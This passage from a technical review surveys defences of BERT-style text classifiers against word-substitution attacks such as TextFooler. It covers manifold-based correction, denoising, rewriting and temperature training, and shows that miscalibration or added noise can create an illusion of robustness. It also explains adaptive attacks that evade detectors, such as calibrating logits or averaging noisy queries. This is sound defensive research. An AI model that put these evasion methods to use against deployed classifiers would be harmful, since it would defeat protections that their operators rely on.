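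Dang and Ma tested this idea by running TextFooler against a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2. They used two measures of how far the embeddings of the attacked texts, as a group, were from those of clean texts. The Wasserstein distance is based on how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of points within each set with the similarity of points between the sets.

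| Sets compared | Wasserstein distance | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the clean texts in class 0 | 19.66 | 0.00068 |
| All clean and all attacked texts | 30.76 | 0.00254 |
| Class 0, clean and attacked | 88.86 | 0.00353 |
| Class 1, clean and attacked | 56.31 | 0.00183 |

The distances within each class are weak evidence that attacked texts leave the manifold. A successful attack has to move an embedding across the decision boundary, so the embedding will end up far from its own class even if it lands among normal texts of the other class. Comparing all texts, rather than each class separately, avoids some of this problem. In that comparison, the Wasserstein distance is 1.6 times its value between two halves of one clean class, and the MMD is 3.7 times its value.

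They also measured local intrinsic dimension (LID), which estimates how many dimensions the points around an embedding fill. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) gives the formula as

LID = −1 / [average of log(rᵢ / rₖ)]

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and the average covers the k nearest. If the three nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the LID is 3.3. If they are at 0.9, 0.95 and 1, it is 19, because in a space with many dimensions most neighbours are almost equally far away.

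The mean LID was 23.74 for clean texts and 28.20 for attacked ones (p ≈ 10⁻⁴²). A difference this reliable can still be too small to identify individual texts. If Dang and Ma measured all 1,821 test sentences in both versions, the p-value implies a standard deviation of about 10, so the means are less than half a standard deviation apart. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a detector that split the texts at the midpoint between the means would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MC2F does not use LID to detect attacks.

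Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, provide better evidence. They trained a model of clean embeddings and measured how far other embeddings were from it. On long film reviews, texts altered by BERT-Attack were clearly further away than clean ones. Replacing the same proportion of words with random synonyms hardly changed the distances, so replacing words does not by itself make a text's embedding unusual.

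This may be because these attacks stop as soon as the model's answer changes. The altered text would then sit just past the decision boundary, in the gap between the classes where there are few examples. An attacker could move the text out of this gap by replacing more words.

### How MC2F finds and corrects unusual embeddings

MC2F uses a normalizing flow to estimate how likely an embedding is. A normalizing flow is a model that learns a reversible way to stretch and squeeze a simple bell-shaped distribution until it matches the training data. Suppose a one-dimensional flow doubles every number and adds 10. An embedding of 12 comes from 1, where the standard bell curve has a height of 0.242. Doubling spreads the points over twice the length, so the density at 12 is half that, or 0.121. An embedding of 18 comes from 4, and its density is about 0.00007.

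MC2F does this gradually, with a flow that carries each point along a path. The log-likelihood of an embedding z is

log p(z) = log p₀(z₀) − total expansion along the path from z₀ to z

where z₀ is the point in the bell-shaped distribution that the flow carries to z, and p₀ is the density there. The model also learns a different way of measuring distance for each part of the space, because groups of texts may differ in shape and dimension.

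If the log-likelihood is below a threshold τ, MC2F flags the embedding as suspicious. A solver then searches for the shortest path, by the learned measure of distance, from the flagged embedding to the region of clean texts, and the classifier receives the end point. If the log-likelihood is above τ, the classifier receives the original embedding.

The nearest clean region can belong to the wrong class. Suppose positive reviews lie around +5 on a line and negative ones around −5, and an attack moves a positive review from +4 to −1. The nearest normal reviews are now negative, so the correction would make the wrong answer more certain. To discourage this, Dang and Ma attack clean texts during training, correct the results and penalise any difference between the classifier's answers. The penalty is

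2 · arccos(Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities the classifier gives to label i for the clean and corrected embeddings. If it gives 90% and 10% in both cases, the penalty is 0. If the correction reverses these figures, the penalty is 1.85.

### False alarms and missed attacks

Because unflagged embeddings pass unchanged, MC2F can lose clean accuracy only on clean texts that it flags by mistake:

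change in clean accuracy = false-alarm rate × (accuracy on flagged clean texts after correction − their accuracy before)

Suppose a detector flags 100 of 1,000 clean texts, and the classifier labels 80 of those 100 correctly before correction and 70 after. Clean accuracy falls by one percentage point. If the detector flagged only 10 clean texts, clean accuracy could fall by at most one point, even if the classifier mislabelled all 10 after correction. But a threshold that flags fewer clean texts also misses more attacks, and the missed attacks reach an ordinary, unprotected classifier.

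Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) show in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that this balance differs between datasets. Their detector fits a bell-shaped distribution to the embeddings of each class and flags texts with a low likelihood. They set the threshold to flag 10% of clean texts. When TextFooler was used to attack a BERT model, the detector caught 96.6% of altered texts in a set of long film reviews and 95.8% in AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. It caught 66.1% in SST-2, which contains short sentences.

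Dang and Ma say they chose the threshold, 0.3, on validation data to reach a desired false-alarm rate, but they do not report that rate or the share of attacks that MC2F detects. Without these figures, we cannot tell whether MC2F preserves clean accuracy because it flags few clean texts or because it corrects flagged ones well.

False alarms may also be more common in use than in testing. A detector trained on film reviews may flag many ordinary restaurant reviews because their embeddings are unfamiliar. Other defences lost more clean accuracy on text from a new source, but Dang and Ma did not test MC2F on such text.

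### Results on three datasets

Dang and Ma tested MC2F with BERT-base on SST-2, AG News and Yelp business reviews. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler, both in per cent. Subspace Defense, an earlier method by Zheng and colleagues, keeps only a few directions of each embedding.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB | Subspace Defense | MC2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.71 / 6.10 | 92.01 / 29.40 | 91.36 / 46.30 | 92.71 / 52.60 |
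| AG News | 94.68 / 14.70 | 94.99 / 33.20 | 93.81 / 49.30 | 95.13 / 53.80 |
| Yelp | 95.19 / 5.20 | 95.11 / 28.30 | 93.45 / 47.80 | 95.26 / 54.00 |

MC2F also had the highest accuracy under the other two attacks, at 40.1% to 48.5% under BERT-Attack and 61.5% to 64.3% under TextBugger. If these results hold up, MC2F is more robust than Subspace Defense and 1.3 to 1.8 points more accurate on clean text.

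Clean accuracy on AG News rises by 0.45 points, which is about 34 more correct answers on the 7,600 test articles. If both columns use the same classifier, the gain must come from clean articles that MC2F flagged and moved to the right class. That is possible, but a difference between two training runs could also produce a gain of this size.

The table's comparison with other defences is less direct than it appears. For SST-2 and AG News, the attack results for ordinary fine-tuning, FreeLB and Subspace Defense match those published earlier in *Subspace Defense* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). The average numbers of queries also agree to one decimal place, except for one that differs by one digit. Separate experiments would almost never agree so closely, so Dang and Ma appear to have reused the earlier figures. The FreeLB score that conflicts with Wang and colleagues' result therefore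 probably comes from Zheng and colleagues' model.

In Dang and Ma's tests, TextFooler needed an average of 105 queries against the undefended model on Yelp and 306 on AG News. Longer texts usually take more queries, and according to Nguyen and Luu, Yelp reviews average 179 words and AG News articles 53. Dang and Ma may have used short or shortened reviews, which would make their Yelp results less informative about full-length reviews.

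#### Whether MC2F needs attacked texts

MC2F does not train the classifier on attacked texts, so it does not use adversarial training in the usual sense. But its training algorithm needs an attacked version of each clean embedding, and Dang and Ma do not say which attack they used to produce these versions. If they used the same attacks for training and testing, the results may overstate how well MC2F handles attacks it was not trained on.

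Making these examples also takes computation. Running TextFooler on all of AG News's roughly 120,000 texts, at 306 queries each, would take about 37 million forward passes. MC2F's predictions must take longer than an ordinary model's, because it has to follow the flow for every text it classifies and run the solver for every text it flags. Dang and Ma don't report how much longer, or how long training takes.

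Their experiments on AG News suggest that the attacked examples are not essential:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.68% | 14.7% |
| Full MC2F | 95.13% | 53.8% |
| Without the penalty for changed answers | 94.76% | 48.6% |
| Without the term that preserves the data's shape | 93.41% | 32.9% |
| Without the likelihood term | 93.22% | 32.6% |

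The penalty for changed answers is the only part of the training loss that uses attacked texts. Without this penalty, MC2F kept 34 of its 39 points of added robustness and was still slightly more accurate on clean text than ordinary fine-tuning. This version is better evidence than the full one that a defence can improve robustness with little extra computation, although the amount it needs for prediction is still unknown.

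The last row is harder to explain because accuracy under attack more than doubled without the likelihood term, which trains the flow to model clean text. Some of MC2F's robustness may therefore come from something other than recognising attacked texts, such as disturbing the confidence scores that guide TextFooler.

### Attacks aimed at the detector

MC2F corrects only the texts it flags, so an attacker who keeps an embedding's likelihood above the threshold faces an ordinary BERT classifier. An attacker with access to the weights could search for word swaps that change the classifier's answer while keeping the likelihood high. Dang and Ma report no such attack.

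Yoo and colleagues tried a simpler attack on their own detector. The attacker knows how the detector works but cannot see its parameters. It keeps replacing words after the classifier's answer changes, until the text looks more typical of the wrong class. They measured how often the detector would rate a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random clean one. On long film reviews altered by TextFooler, this rate fell from 97.7% to 94.7% for BERT and from 98.6% to 92.9% for RoBERTa. The attack needed more queries per text, up from 625 to 786 for RoBERTa.

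The detector was therefore still useful against this attacker. They found that an attacker with full access to the weights could evade it, but the altered texts had more grammatical errors and kept less of the original meaning, so human readers or another kind of detector might notice them.

Earlier work on images gives more reason for caution. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack on a detector based on LID, the measure that Dang and Ma use to motivate their defence. The detector accepted 97% of the altered images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. Researchers who correct images now often test their defences against adaptive attacks, as in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), which Dang and Ma cite, and *MANI-Pure* (2025).

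Dang and Ma's paper appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, but nobody seems to have replicated its results independently. Even if other researchers confirm the published scores, MC2F would not remove the trade-off entirely, because setting its threshold still means choosing between false alarms and missed attacks.

### Defences that correct every embedding

Other defences in this family have no threshold and change the embedding of every text. Nguyen and Luu's method, TMD, trains a generator to produce embeddings like those of clean texts. For each new text, it generates several candidate embeddings and gives the classifier the one closest to the text's own embedding.

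This hardly affected clean accuracy, which fell by at most 0.23 points across three language models and three datasets. With BERT, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 27.9% to 50.0% on AG News, from 2.3% to 44.2% on long film reviews and from 10.5% to 40.9% on Yelp. These figures are not directly comparable with Dang and Ma's, because Nguyen and Luu limited the share of words an attack could replace. The results still show that a defence can preserve clean accuracy without selecting which texts to correct.

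TMD works only if its generator can represent separate clusters of texts. When Nguyen and Luu used a generator that produces a single connected region of embeddings, accuracy under BERT-Attack on long film reviews fell from 33.7% to 4.3%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 92%. Trying to match the original embedding more closely, by generating more candidates beyond a certain number or by refining them step by step, made the model slightly less robust. Nguyen and Luu suspect that a very close match can lie outside the region of clean texts. TMD also draws its candidates at random, so some of its robustness may come from unpredictable outputs, as with PURE.

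#### Keeping only the directions that clean texts use

Zheng and colleagues found that the embeddings of clean SST-2 sentences vary mainly along a few directions, and that attacks mostly change them along other directions. Their Subspace Defense compresses each embedding to a few numbers, then expands it again, discarding what the compression doesn't preserve. Two extra terms in the training loss train it to reproduce the original embedding and to make the discarded part statistically independent of the part it keeps. Subspace Defense keeps the main directions in which whole texts differ, whereas PURE removes the largest direction among a text's tokens.

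The full method includes adversarial training, but Zheng and colleagues also tested it without:

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Subspace Defense | Without adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.1 / 6.1 | 91.3 / 46.3 | 92.1 / 36.4 |
| AG News | 94.7 / 14.7 | 93.8 / 49.3 | 93.5 / 41.0 |
| Long film reviews | 92.1 / 5.3 | 92.3 / 78.6 | 92.2 / 45.5 |

Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler. Without adversarial training, Subspace Defense lost no clean accuracy on the two film-review datasets and lost 1.2 points on AG News. On SST-2, it scored higher than PURE on both measures (PURE reached 90.88% and 30.37%), and the undefended models in the two studies were almost equally robust. It needs only two small linear layers, so it should slow prediction very little. Zheng and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knows which directions it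 keeps.

#### Removing noise from embeddings

*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher robustness than Dang and Ma. The method trains a small network to predict random noise added to clean embeddings. To classify a text, the model makes ten noisy copies of the embedding, uses this network to remove noise from each in five steps, and averages the results. On AG News, DiffuseDef with adversarial training reached 94.8% clean accuracy and 84.5% under TextFooler, compared with 94.4% and 10.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. DiffuseDef without adversarial training still reached 80.3% under TextFooler. Dang and Ma did not include DiffuseDef in their comparison, although it came out more than a year before MC2F.

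The defence needs 5.8 times as much computation per prediction as ordinary BERT. With one denoising step instead of five, it needs 2.1 times as much. The number of steps made little difference to robustness when the model averaged ten copies.

They also tested attackers who can see the model's weights. For the version with adversarial training, accuracy on AG News fell to 59.4% under one attack and 68.1% under another. On long film reviews, the same attacks reduced it to 50.3% and 28.2%. An undefended model does far worse, but these results show that TextFooler misses many of the remaining errors.

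### Rewriting the text

A defender can also correct the words themselves before they reach the classifier. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) presents randomly rewriting a text as another way to move it back to the manifold of normal examples. The output is ordinary text, so the defender can often leave the classifier unchanged.

*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a method that makes several copies of a text, hides random words in each and uses BERT to fill the gaps. This is meant to replace an attacker's odd choice of word with a more natural one. In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) extend this approach and report that it also works against changes to single characters. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) proposes using a large language model to rewrite the whole text instead.

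Li and colleagues tested a defence called ATINTER in their experiments for DiffuseDef. ATINTER rewrites attacked sentences with T5, a text-generating model fine-tuned for this task.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, ATINTER | Under TextFooler, ordinary | Under TextFooler, ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.4% | 94.2% | 10.2% | 68.0% |
| Long film reviews | 93.3% | 94.3% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
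| QNLI | 90.8% | 90.4% | 21.5% | 43.0% |

In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. ATINTER lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points on these datasets, but it helped much less on long reviews than on news articles. An attacker can change more words in a long review, and the rewriter has to repair enough of them to restore the right answer.

Rewriting can also require a lot of computation, since a model like T5 produces its output one token at a time and has to do so for every text, clean or not. A rewriter cannot always recover the original meaning either. If an attacker has changed "a riveting film" to "a baffling film", the new text is already fluent, and the rewriter cannot determine the original word from it.

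## Regularisation and random noise, and why their gains can mislead

Denoising a text's embedding or rewriting its words adds computation to every prediction. Regularisation changes the loss that training minimises, which adds little to training time and nothing to prediction time. Another defence adds random noise when the model makes a prediction. Regularisation and random noise can both appear to raise robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, and in one case the reported gain is very large. But both can also disturb the confidence scores that guide standard attacks, which hides the model's errors from those attacks without removing them.

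### Three changes to the loss

A classifier normally learns by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training texts, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. This loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training continues to raise the model's confidence on texts it already labels correctly.

Flooding stops the loss from settling below a chosen level, b. If J is the average loss on a batch of texts, training minimises

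|J − b| + b

Suppose b is 0.1. A loss J of 0.3 stays at 0.3, but a J of 0.04 becomes 0.16, and lowering J further would raise this adjusted loss. Training therefore pushes J back up towards 0.1, the loss on a text whose correct label has a probability of about 90%. Flooding-X, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, applies flooding to text classifiers.

Label smoothing changes the probabilities that training aims for. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. With C labels and a smoothing coefficient ε, the targets are

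1 − ε + ε/C for the correct label, and ε/C for every other label

and training minimises −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, where qᵢ is the target for label i and pᵢ is the model's probability. With two labels and an ε of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the correct label 95%. It rises again if the model becomes more confident than that.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a change to the temperature. A classifier gives each label a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits l into probabilities:

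P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher T brings the probabilities closer together. Raina and colleagues raise T during training, so the model learns to push its logits further apart to reach the same confidence. With two labels, 98% confidence requires a gap of 3.9 between the logits when T is 1, but a gap of 39 when T is 10. If T is then set back to 1 for use, a gap of 39 gives a probability that differs from 1 only in the seventeenth decimal place. This method therefore tends to make the finished model extremely confident, whereas flooding and label smoothing restrain its confidence.

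### What the benchmark found

Wang and Lin compared these methods with adversarial training on six datasets. They call the temperature method TTSO (training-time temperature scaling optimisation) and set T to 10. They also tested TTSO++, which adjusts the temperature for each text, and an adversarial variant of label smoothing. The table shows their results for DeBERTa-base on SST-2, the film-review sentences. The training times come from a different model, RoBERTa-base, and are multiples of the time ordinary fine-tuning takes.

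| Method | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.22% | 8.57% | 39.65% | 1.0 |
| PGD | 94.67% | 8.73% | 38.88% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 95.22% | 10.32% | 44.10% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 95.83% | 11.04% | 47.01% | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 95.22% | 7.36% | 31.74% | 1.2 |
| Label smoothing | 95.22% | 22.24% | 54.48% | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 95.55% | 15.76% | 52.22% | 1.2 |
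| TTSO | 95.66% | 55.02% | 65.84% | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 95.55% | 56.07% | 66.23% | 1.1 |

On these figures, TTSO hardly has a trade-off. It raises accuracy under TextFooler by 46 points, slightly improves clean accuracy and takes about a sixth of PGD's training time. Across BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on four classification datasets, TTSO raised accuracy under TextFooler by 8 to 48 points and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 1.1 points. On two multiple-choice tests of common sense, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy under attack by only about one point.

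Label smoothing gave smaller gains, and the better version depended on the model. Standard smoothing did better than the adversarial variant on DeBERTa, but on RoBERTa it reached only 11.64% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with the variant's 23.50%. Wang and colleagues also tested the adversarial variant on BERT, where it raised accuracy under TextFooler by 1.7 to 13.3 points across all six of their datasets and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 1.1 points. It was more robust than PGD on only two of the six. Even so, an engineer who wants a modest gain for almost no extra computation could reasonably start with label smoothing.

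The evidence that TTSO++ improves on TTSO is weak. It sets the temperature to

T = 10 + 0.5 × H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty. With two labels, entropy measured with natural logarithms is at most 0.69, so T can vary only between 10 and 10.35. Wang and Lin credit this adjustment with gains over TTSO of up to about four points under TextFooler on the classification datasets. They report no variation between training runs, and a change of at most 3.5% in temperature seems too small to explain gains of that size.

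### Later tests of Flooding-X

Flooding-X has not reliably improved robustness in later tests, although its developers found it promising against attacks, according to Wang and colleagues. In the table above, it lowered DeBERTa's accuracy slightly under TextFooler and by about 8 points under TextBugger. Across Wang and Lin's twelve combinations of model and classification dataset, it raised accuracy under TextFooler in seven, by at most 5.2 points, and lowered it in five. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with BERT, it lowered accuracy under TextFooler on four of six datasets.

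These two sets of tests are not independent, because Wang and Lin co-authored both papers. With BERT on SST-2, Flooding-X scored 11.64% under TextFooler in one paper and 4.12% in the other, although the ordinary models scored almost the same in both. Flooding-X's clean accuracy also differed, at 89.84% and 91.76%, so the two runs may have used different flood levels. Wang and Lin cite an independent study by Zhu and Rao, who also found flooding ineffective against attacks.

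Wang and Lin suspect that flooding treats all texts alike and so prevents a model from learning fine distinctions. Flooding also controls only the average loss on a batch. If nine texts have a loss near 0 and the tenth has a loss of 1, the average is about 0.1, the flood level in the earlier example. Flooding would then leave the model almost certain about nine texts and possibly wrong about the tenth.

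### How extreme confidence hides errors from an attack

Suppose TextFooler attacks a very confident classifier that labels "a truly riveting film" positive, with a positive logit 40 higher than the negative one. The invented figures below show the scores TextFooler would get after deleting each word in turn.

| Text | Logit gap | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truly riveting film | 40 | 100.0000000% | 98.2% |
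| Without "truly" | 36 | 100.0000000% | 97.3% |
| Without "riveting" | 24 | 100.0000000% | 91.7% |
| Without "film" | 39 | 100.0000000% | 98.0% |

At a temperature of 1, all four scores look the same, so TextFooler cannot identify the most important word or the most damaging substitute. It then changes words more or less at random, which Jin and colleagues found to be a much weaker attack. But the classifier is no harder to fool, because a swap that takes the gap below zero would still change its answer.

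Dividing the logits by 10 makes the differences visible again. It cannot change the model's answer, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order. An altered text that fools the rescaled model therefore also fools the original.

Raina and colleagues tested this on an ordinary DeBERTa classifier trained on MR, a set of film-review sentences they call Rotten Tomatoes. They lowered the temperature at prediction time until the model's average confidence was 99.98%. This can't change the model's answer to any given text, yet its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. On news articles, the same adjustment raised accuracy from 31.63% to 84.79%. They call such a gain an illusion of robustness.

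They also compared how TextFooler ranked the words of each sentence before and after the change. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The extreme scores had therefore disrupted the ranking that guides the attack.

Very low confidence can have a similar effect. At a high enough temperature, every score for a two-label task is just above 50%, and the differences between words again become very small. This hindered TextFooler less, and the model's accuracy against it rose only to 20.98%. Against DeepWordBug, an attack that changes characters, accuracy rose from 20.11% to 32.18%.

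### What happened after calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its answers are correct when it is 80% confident. Raina and colleagues used calibration to recover the signal that the attack needs:

1. Take some labelled texts and find the temperature that minimises the average of −log p for their correct labels.
2. Run the attack on a copy of the model with its logits divided by that temperature.
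3. Test the altered texts on the original model.

Finding the temperature means adjusting a single number, so it takes little computation. The table shows their results with DeBERTa on MR.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler, uncalibrated | Under TextFooler, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96% | 17.82% | 17.80% |
| Ordinary, then made overconfident | 88.96% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
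| Ordinary, with gradient normalisation | 88.56% | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| DDi-AT | 87.90% | 56.54% | 18.36% |
| PGD, with gradient normalisation | 88.59% | 58.02% | 17.73% |
| ASCC, with gradient normalisation | 87.77% | 54.32% | 15.13% |
| PGD | 88.24% | 19.92% | 19.90% |
| FreeLB | 88.74% | 19.51% | 19.50% |
| ASCC | 87.77% | 15.13% | 15.10% |

DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training that had given promising results on images. Raina and colleagues found that it appeared to triple robustness to TextFooler, but calibration removed almost all of the gain. They traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, which scales every weight update to the same size. Ordinary updates shrink as the loss approaches zero, but normalised ones do not, which may be why the logits keep growing. Adding gradient normalisation to PGD, ASCC and even ordinary training also produced illusory gains. Without it,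 PGD and FreeLB gained only about two points over ordinary training, but calibration did not remove those gains.

Miscalibration can also hide a real improvement, making the more robust of two models look worse under default attacks. Giving DDi-AT seven search steps for each perturbation instead of three lowered its uncalibrated accuracy under PWWS from 61.07% to 40.06%, but raised its calibrated accuracy from 23.08% to 31.21%. Ordinary training had a calibrated accuracy of 20.42%.

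Calibration on clean texts did not work for the model with very low confidence, whose accuracy under TextFooler rose slightly, to 21.89%. Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature at which an attack did the most damage, which brought accuracy back down to 17.82%. This search takes much longer because each temperature requires another round of attacks, and a company whose model is under attack might notice the many similar queries.

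They also tried a simpler check, reusing texts that had fooled an ordinary model. The DDi-AT model was 52.47% accurate on these texts, compared with 18.36% when they attacked a calibrated copy of it. Reusing attacks from another model can therefore miss many of a model's errors.

To rescale a model's confidence scores, an attacker needs either the logits or very precise scores. If a company's interface rounds its scores to two decimal places, calibration cannot recover the lost digits. Rounding makes an attack harder in practice, but the model's errors remain, and an attacker can still find them by obtaining the logits or using an attack that needs only the predicted label.

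### Whether TTSO's gains are real

Raina and colleagues checked their own training method in the same way. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy on MR under TextFooler was 56.62% before calibration and 26.83% after it. Ordinary training with the same gradient normalisation gave 18.79%, so the apparent gain was 38 points and the real gain was 8. Clean accuracy fell by one point. Combining the high temperature with FreeLB raised accuracy under attack after calibration from 19.51% to 25.17% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

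The real gain also depended on the data. At a temperature of 10, calibrated accuracy under TextFooler rose by about four points on a test of grammatical acceptability but fell by about two on a task that matches questions with answers. At a temperature of 50, it rose by almost three points on the matching task. On news articles, a temperature of 20 lowered it from 29.46% to 23.50%. The method helped on news articles when the researchers used only about a tenth of the training data, and they could not explain the difference. On posts labelled by emotion, a temperature of 200 raised calibrated accuracy from 6.53% to 11.82% but lowered clean accuracy by 7 points.

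They suggest that the method works because an attack has to cross a wider gap between the logits, but leave a fuller explanation to future work. The wider gap cannot be the whole explanation, because multiplying every logit by 10 makes both the gap and the effect of each word swap ten times larger, so the same swaps still change the answer.

Wang and Lin ran their attacks with default settings and do not mention calibrating the models first. The two papers overlap on MR and on MRPC, a test of paraphrase recognition. The table gives DeBERTa-base's accuracy under TextFooler at training temperatures of 1 and 10.

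| Dataset | Raina and colleagues, calibrated | Wang and Lin, default attack |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 18.79% → 23.23% | 9.94% → 47.84% |
| MRPC | 38.83% → 43.92% | 2.96% → 50.78% |

The starting points differ a good deal, so the teams' models or attack settings must have differed too. The gains differ far more, at 4 and 5 points with calibration and 38 and 48 points without it. Wang and Lin's TTSO scores look much more like the uncalibrated scores in Raina and colleagues' experiments, where an undefended model reached 54.35%.

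Wang and Lin attribute TTSO's success to softer predictions, which they say counteract the illusion of robustness. The temperature does soften predictions during training, but Raina and colleagues found that the finished model has much larger gaps between its logits and produces the illusion unless the evaluator calibrates it. Consistent with this, TextBugger needed an average of 110 queries per text against the TTSO model on SST-2, compared with 44 against the ordinary model, as might happen if the attack could not identify which word swaps help.

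In Raina and colleagues' test at a temperature of 200, about a fifth of the apparent gain remained after calibration. If the same were true of TTSO on SST-2, its 46-point gain would shrink to about 10, and its accuracy under TextFooler would be about 18%. This estimate is rough because the temperature and the data were different. That accuracy would still be better than ordinary fine-tuning's, but no better than the 22.24% for label smoothing, which calibration should reduce less because label smoothing keeps confidence well below 100%. Nobody appears to have published the calibrated scores needed to compare them.

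Raina and colleagues say researchers should also test other defences for this illusion, including TMD, Nguyen and Luu's method of moving embeddings back towards those of clean texts.

### Adding noise when the model predicts

Random noise can interfere with the same confidence scores in a different way. Several defences randomly change a text or the model's representation of it. SAFER swaps in random synonyms, DNE mixes the embeddings of synonyms, AdvFooler adds noise inside the model, and random masking, by Zeng and colleagues, hides randomly chosen words.

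The defender can take a vote over many random versions of the same text. If f is the original classifier and Z is a random version of the text x, the smoothed classifier gives the answer

g(x) = the label c for which Pr[f(Z) = c] is largest

Ideally, changing a few words will alter some of the votes but not the result. Wang and colleagues tested three of these defences with BERT. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler, then under TextBugger, in per cent.

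| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | SAFER | DNE | AdvFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.09 / 6.32 / 30.37 | 91.76 / 7.58 / 32.62 | 86.72 / 10.94 / 24.11 | 90.55 / 11.56 / 39.09 |
| SUBJ | 97.40 / 25.30 / 63.15 | 97.25 / 32.90 / 68.05 | 95.80 / 48.45 / 59.45 | 96.97 / 35.96 / 70.19 |
| CR | 92.28 / 3.99 / 36.70 | 93.09 / 9.84 / 44.95 | 88.74 / 11.81 / 35.16 | 89.64 / 11.91 / 48.65 |
| MR | 85.64 / 5.35 / 24.86 | 86.30 / 10.79 / 31.80 | 82.49 / 7.04 / 14.67 | 83.28 / 14.94 / 33.18 |
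| MRPC | 84.40 / 2.32 / 3.25 | 84.46 / 3.07 / 3.30 | 73.04 / 21.97 / 4.70 | 83.46 / 4.67 / 7.64 |
| SICK | 86.93 / 20.81 / 26.42 | 86.85 / 27.78 / 34.10 | 82.13 / 29.49 / 19.38 | 85.73 / 30.91 / 33.79 |

SAFER changed clean accuracy by less than one point in either direction, but it raised accuracy under TextFooler attacks by only 1 to 8 points. AdvFooler raised it more on every dataset but also lost more clean accuracy.

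DNE lost clean accuracy on all six datasets, by 1.6 to 11.4 points. It raised accuracy under TextFooler on all of them, but on five it was less accurate under TextBugger than ordinary fine-tuning. TextBugger relies partly on misspellings, which training on mixtures of synonyms does not directly protect against. DNE is also a doubtful example of a defence without adversarial training. Wang and Lin, and Raina and colleagues, class it as a form of adversarial training because it identifies a region around each word's synonyms in which to perturb the embeddings.

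### Searching through the noise

TextFooler normally queries the model once for each version of a text and compares the scores. If the model is noisy, a score may fall because of the deleted word or because of the noise, and a single query is not enough to distinguish these causes.

Suppose deleting "riveting" lowers the model's average confidence by 4 percentage points and deleting "film" lowers it by 1. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 7. A search that makes one query for each word will then rank "riveting" above "film" only about 66% of the time. With dozens of words and candidate substitutes to compare, the search will make many such mistakes.

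If the attacker repeats each query 50 times and averages the results, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1 point, and the ranking is right more than 99.8% of the time. Averaging is the proper test because it estimates the model's long-run average score, which determines how the smoothed classifier votes. The attack takes 50 times as long but doesn't require access to the model's weights. An evaluator who has the model can also run the search on a copy with the noise switched off, then test the altered texts on the noisy original.

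Noise can also make a model look less robust than it is. An attack stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer. If a noisy model misclassifies an altered text in only one run out of ten, an attack that makes many queries will probably trigger an error eventually and be counted as a success, even though the model would usually classify that text correctly. The evaluator should therefore run the model many times on each attack's final text and report how often it is right.

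Wang and colleagues ran their attacks on these defences with default settings, so the attacks compared the results of single queries. As with PURE, it is unknown how much of the gain from SAFER and AdvFooler would remain if attacks averaged results over repeated queries.

### Earlier defences that failed under adaptive attack

Researchers in image recognition had already met these problems. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they hid the gradient an attacker uses to raise the model's loss. The researchers designed attacks that defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Some of the defences used randomness, and the attacks averaged over it.

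Many developers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but these were often too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had broken thirteen published defences already tested this way. They had to tailor each attack to the defence because no single method worked on all thirteen.

Raina and colleagues see extreme confidence as the text version of the same failure. Calibration is a useful minimum test for any text classifier, but it cannot establish that a defence is robust, because it removes only one known obstacle to an attack's search and the defence may create others.

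### Guarantees from random versions

A certificate avoids this uncertainty because it covers every permitted attack, including ones that nobody has designed yet. SAFER can provide a certificate if the random versions of the original text are similar enough to those of an attacked text.

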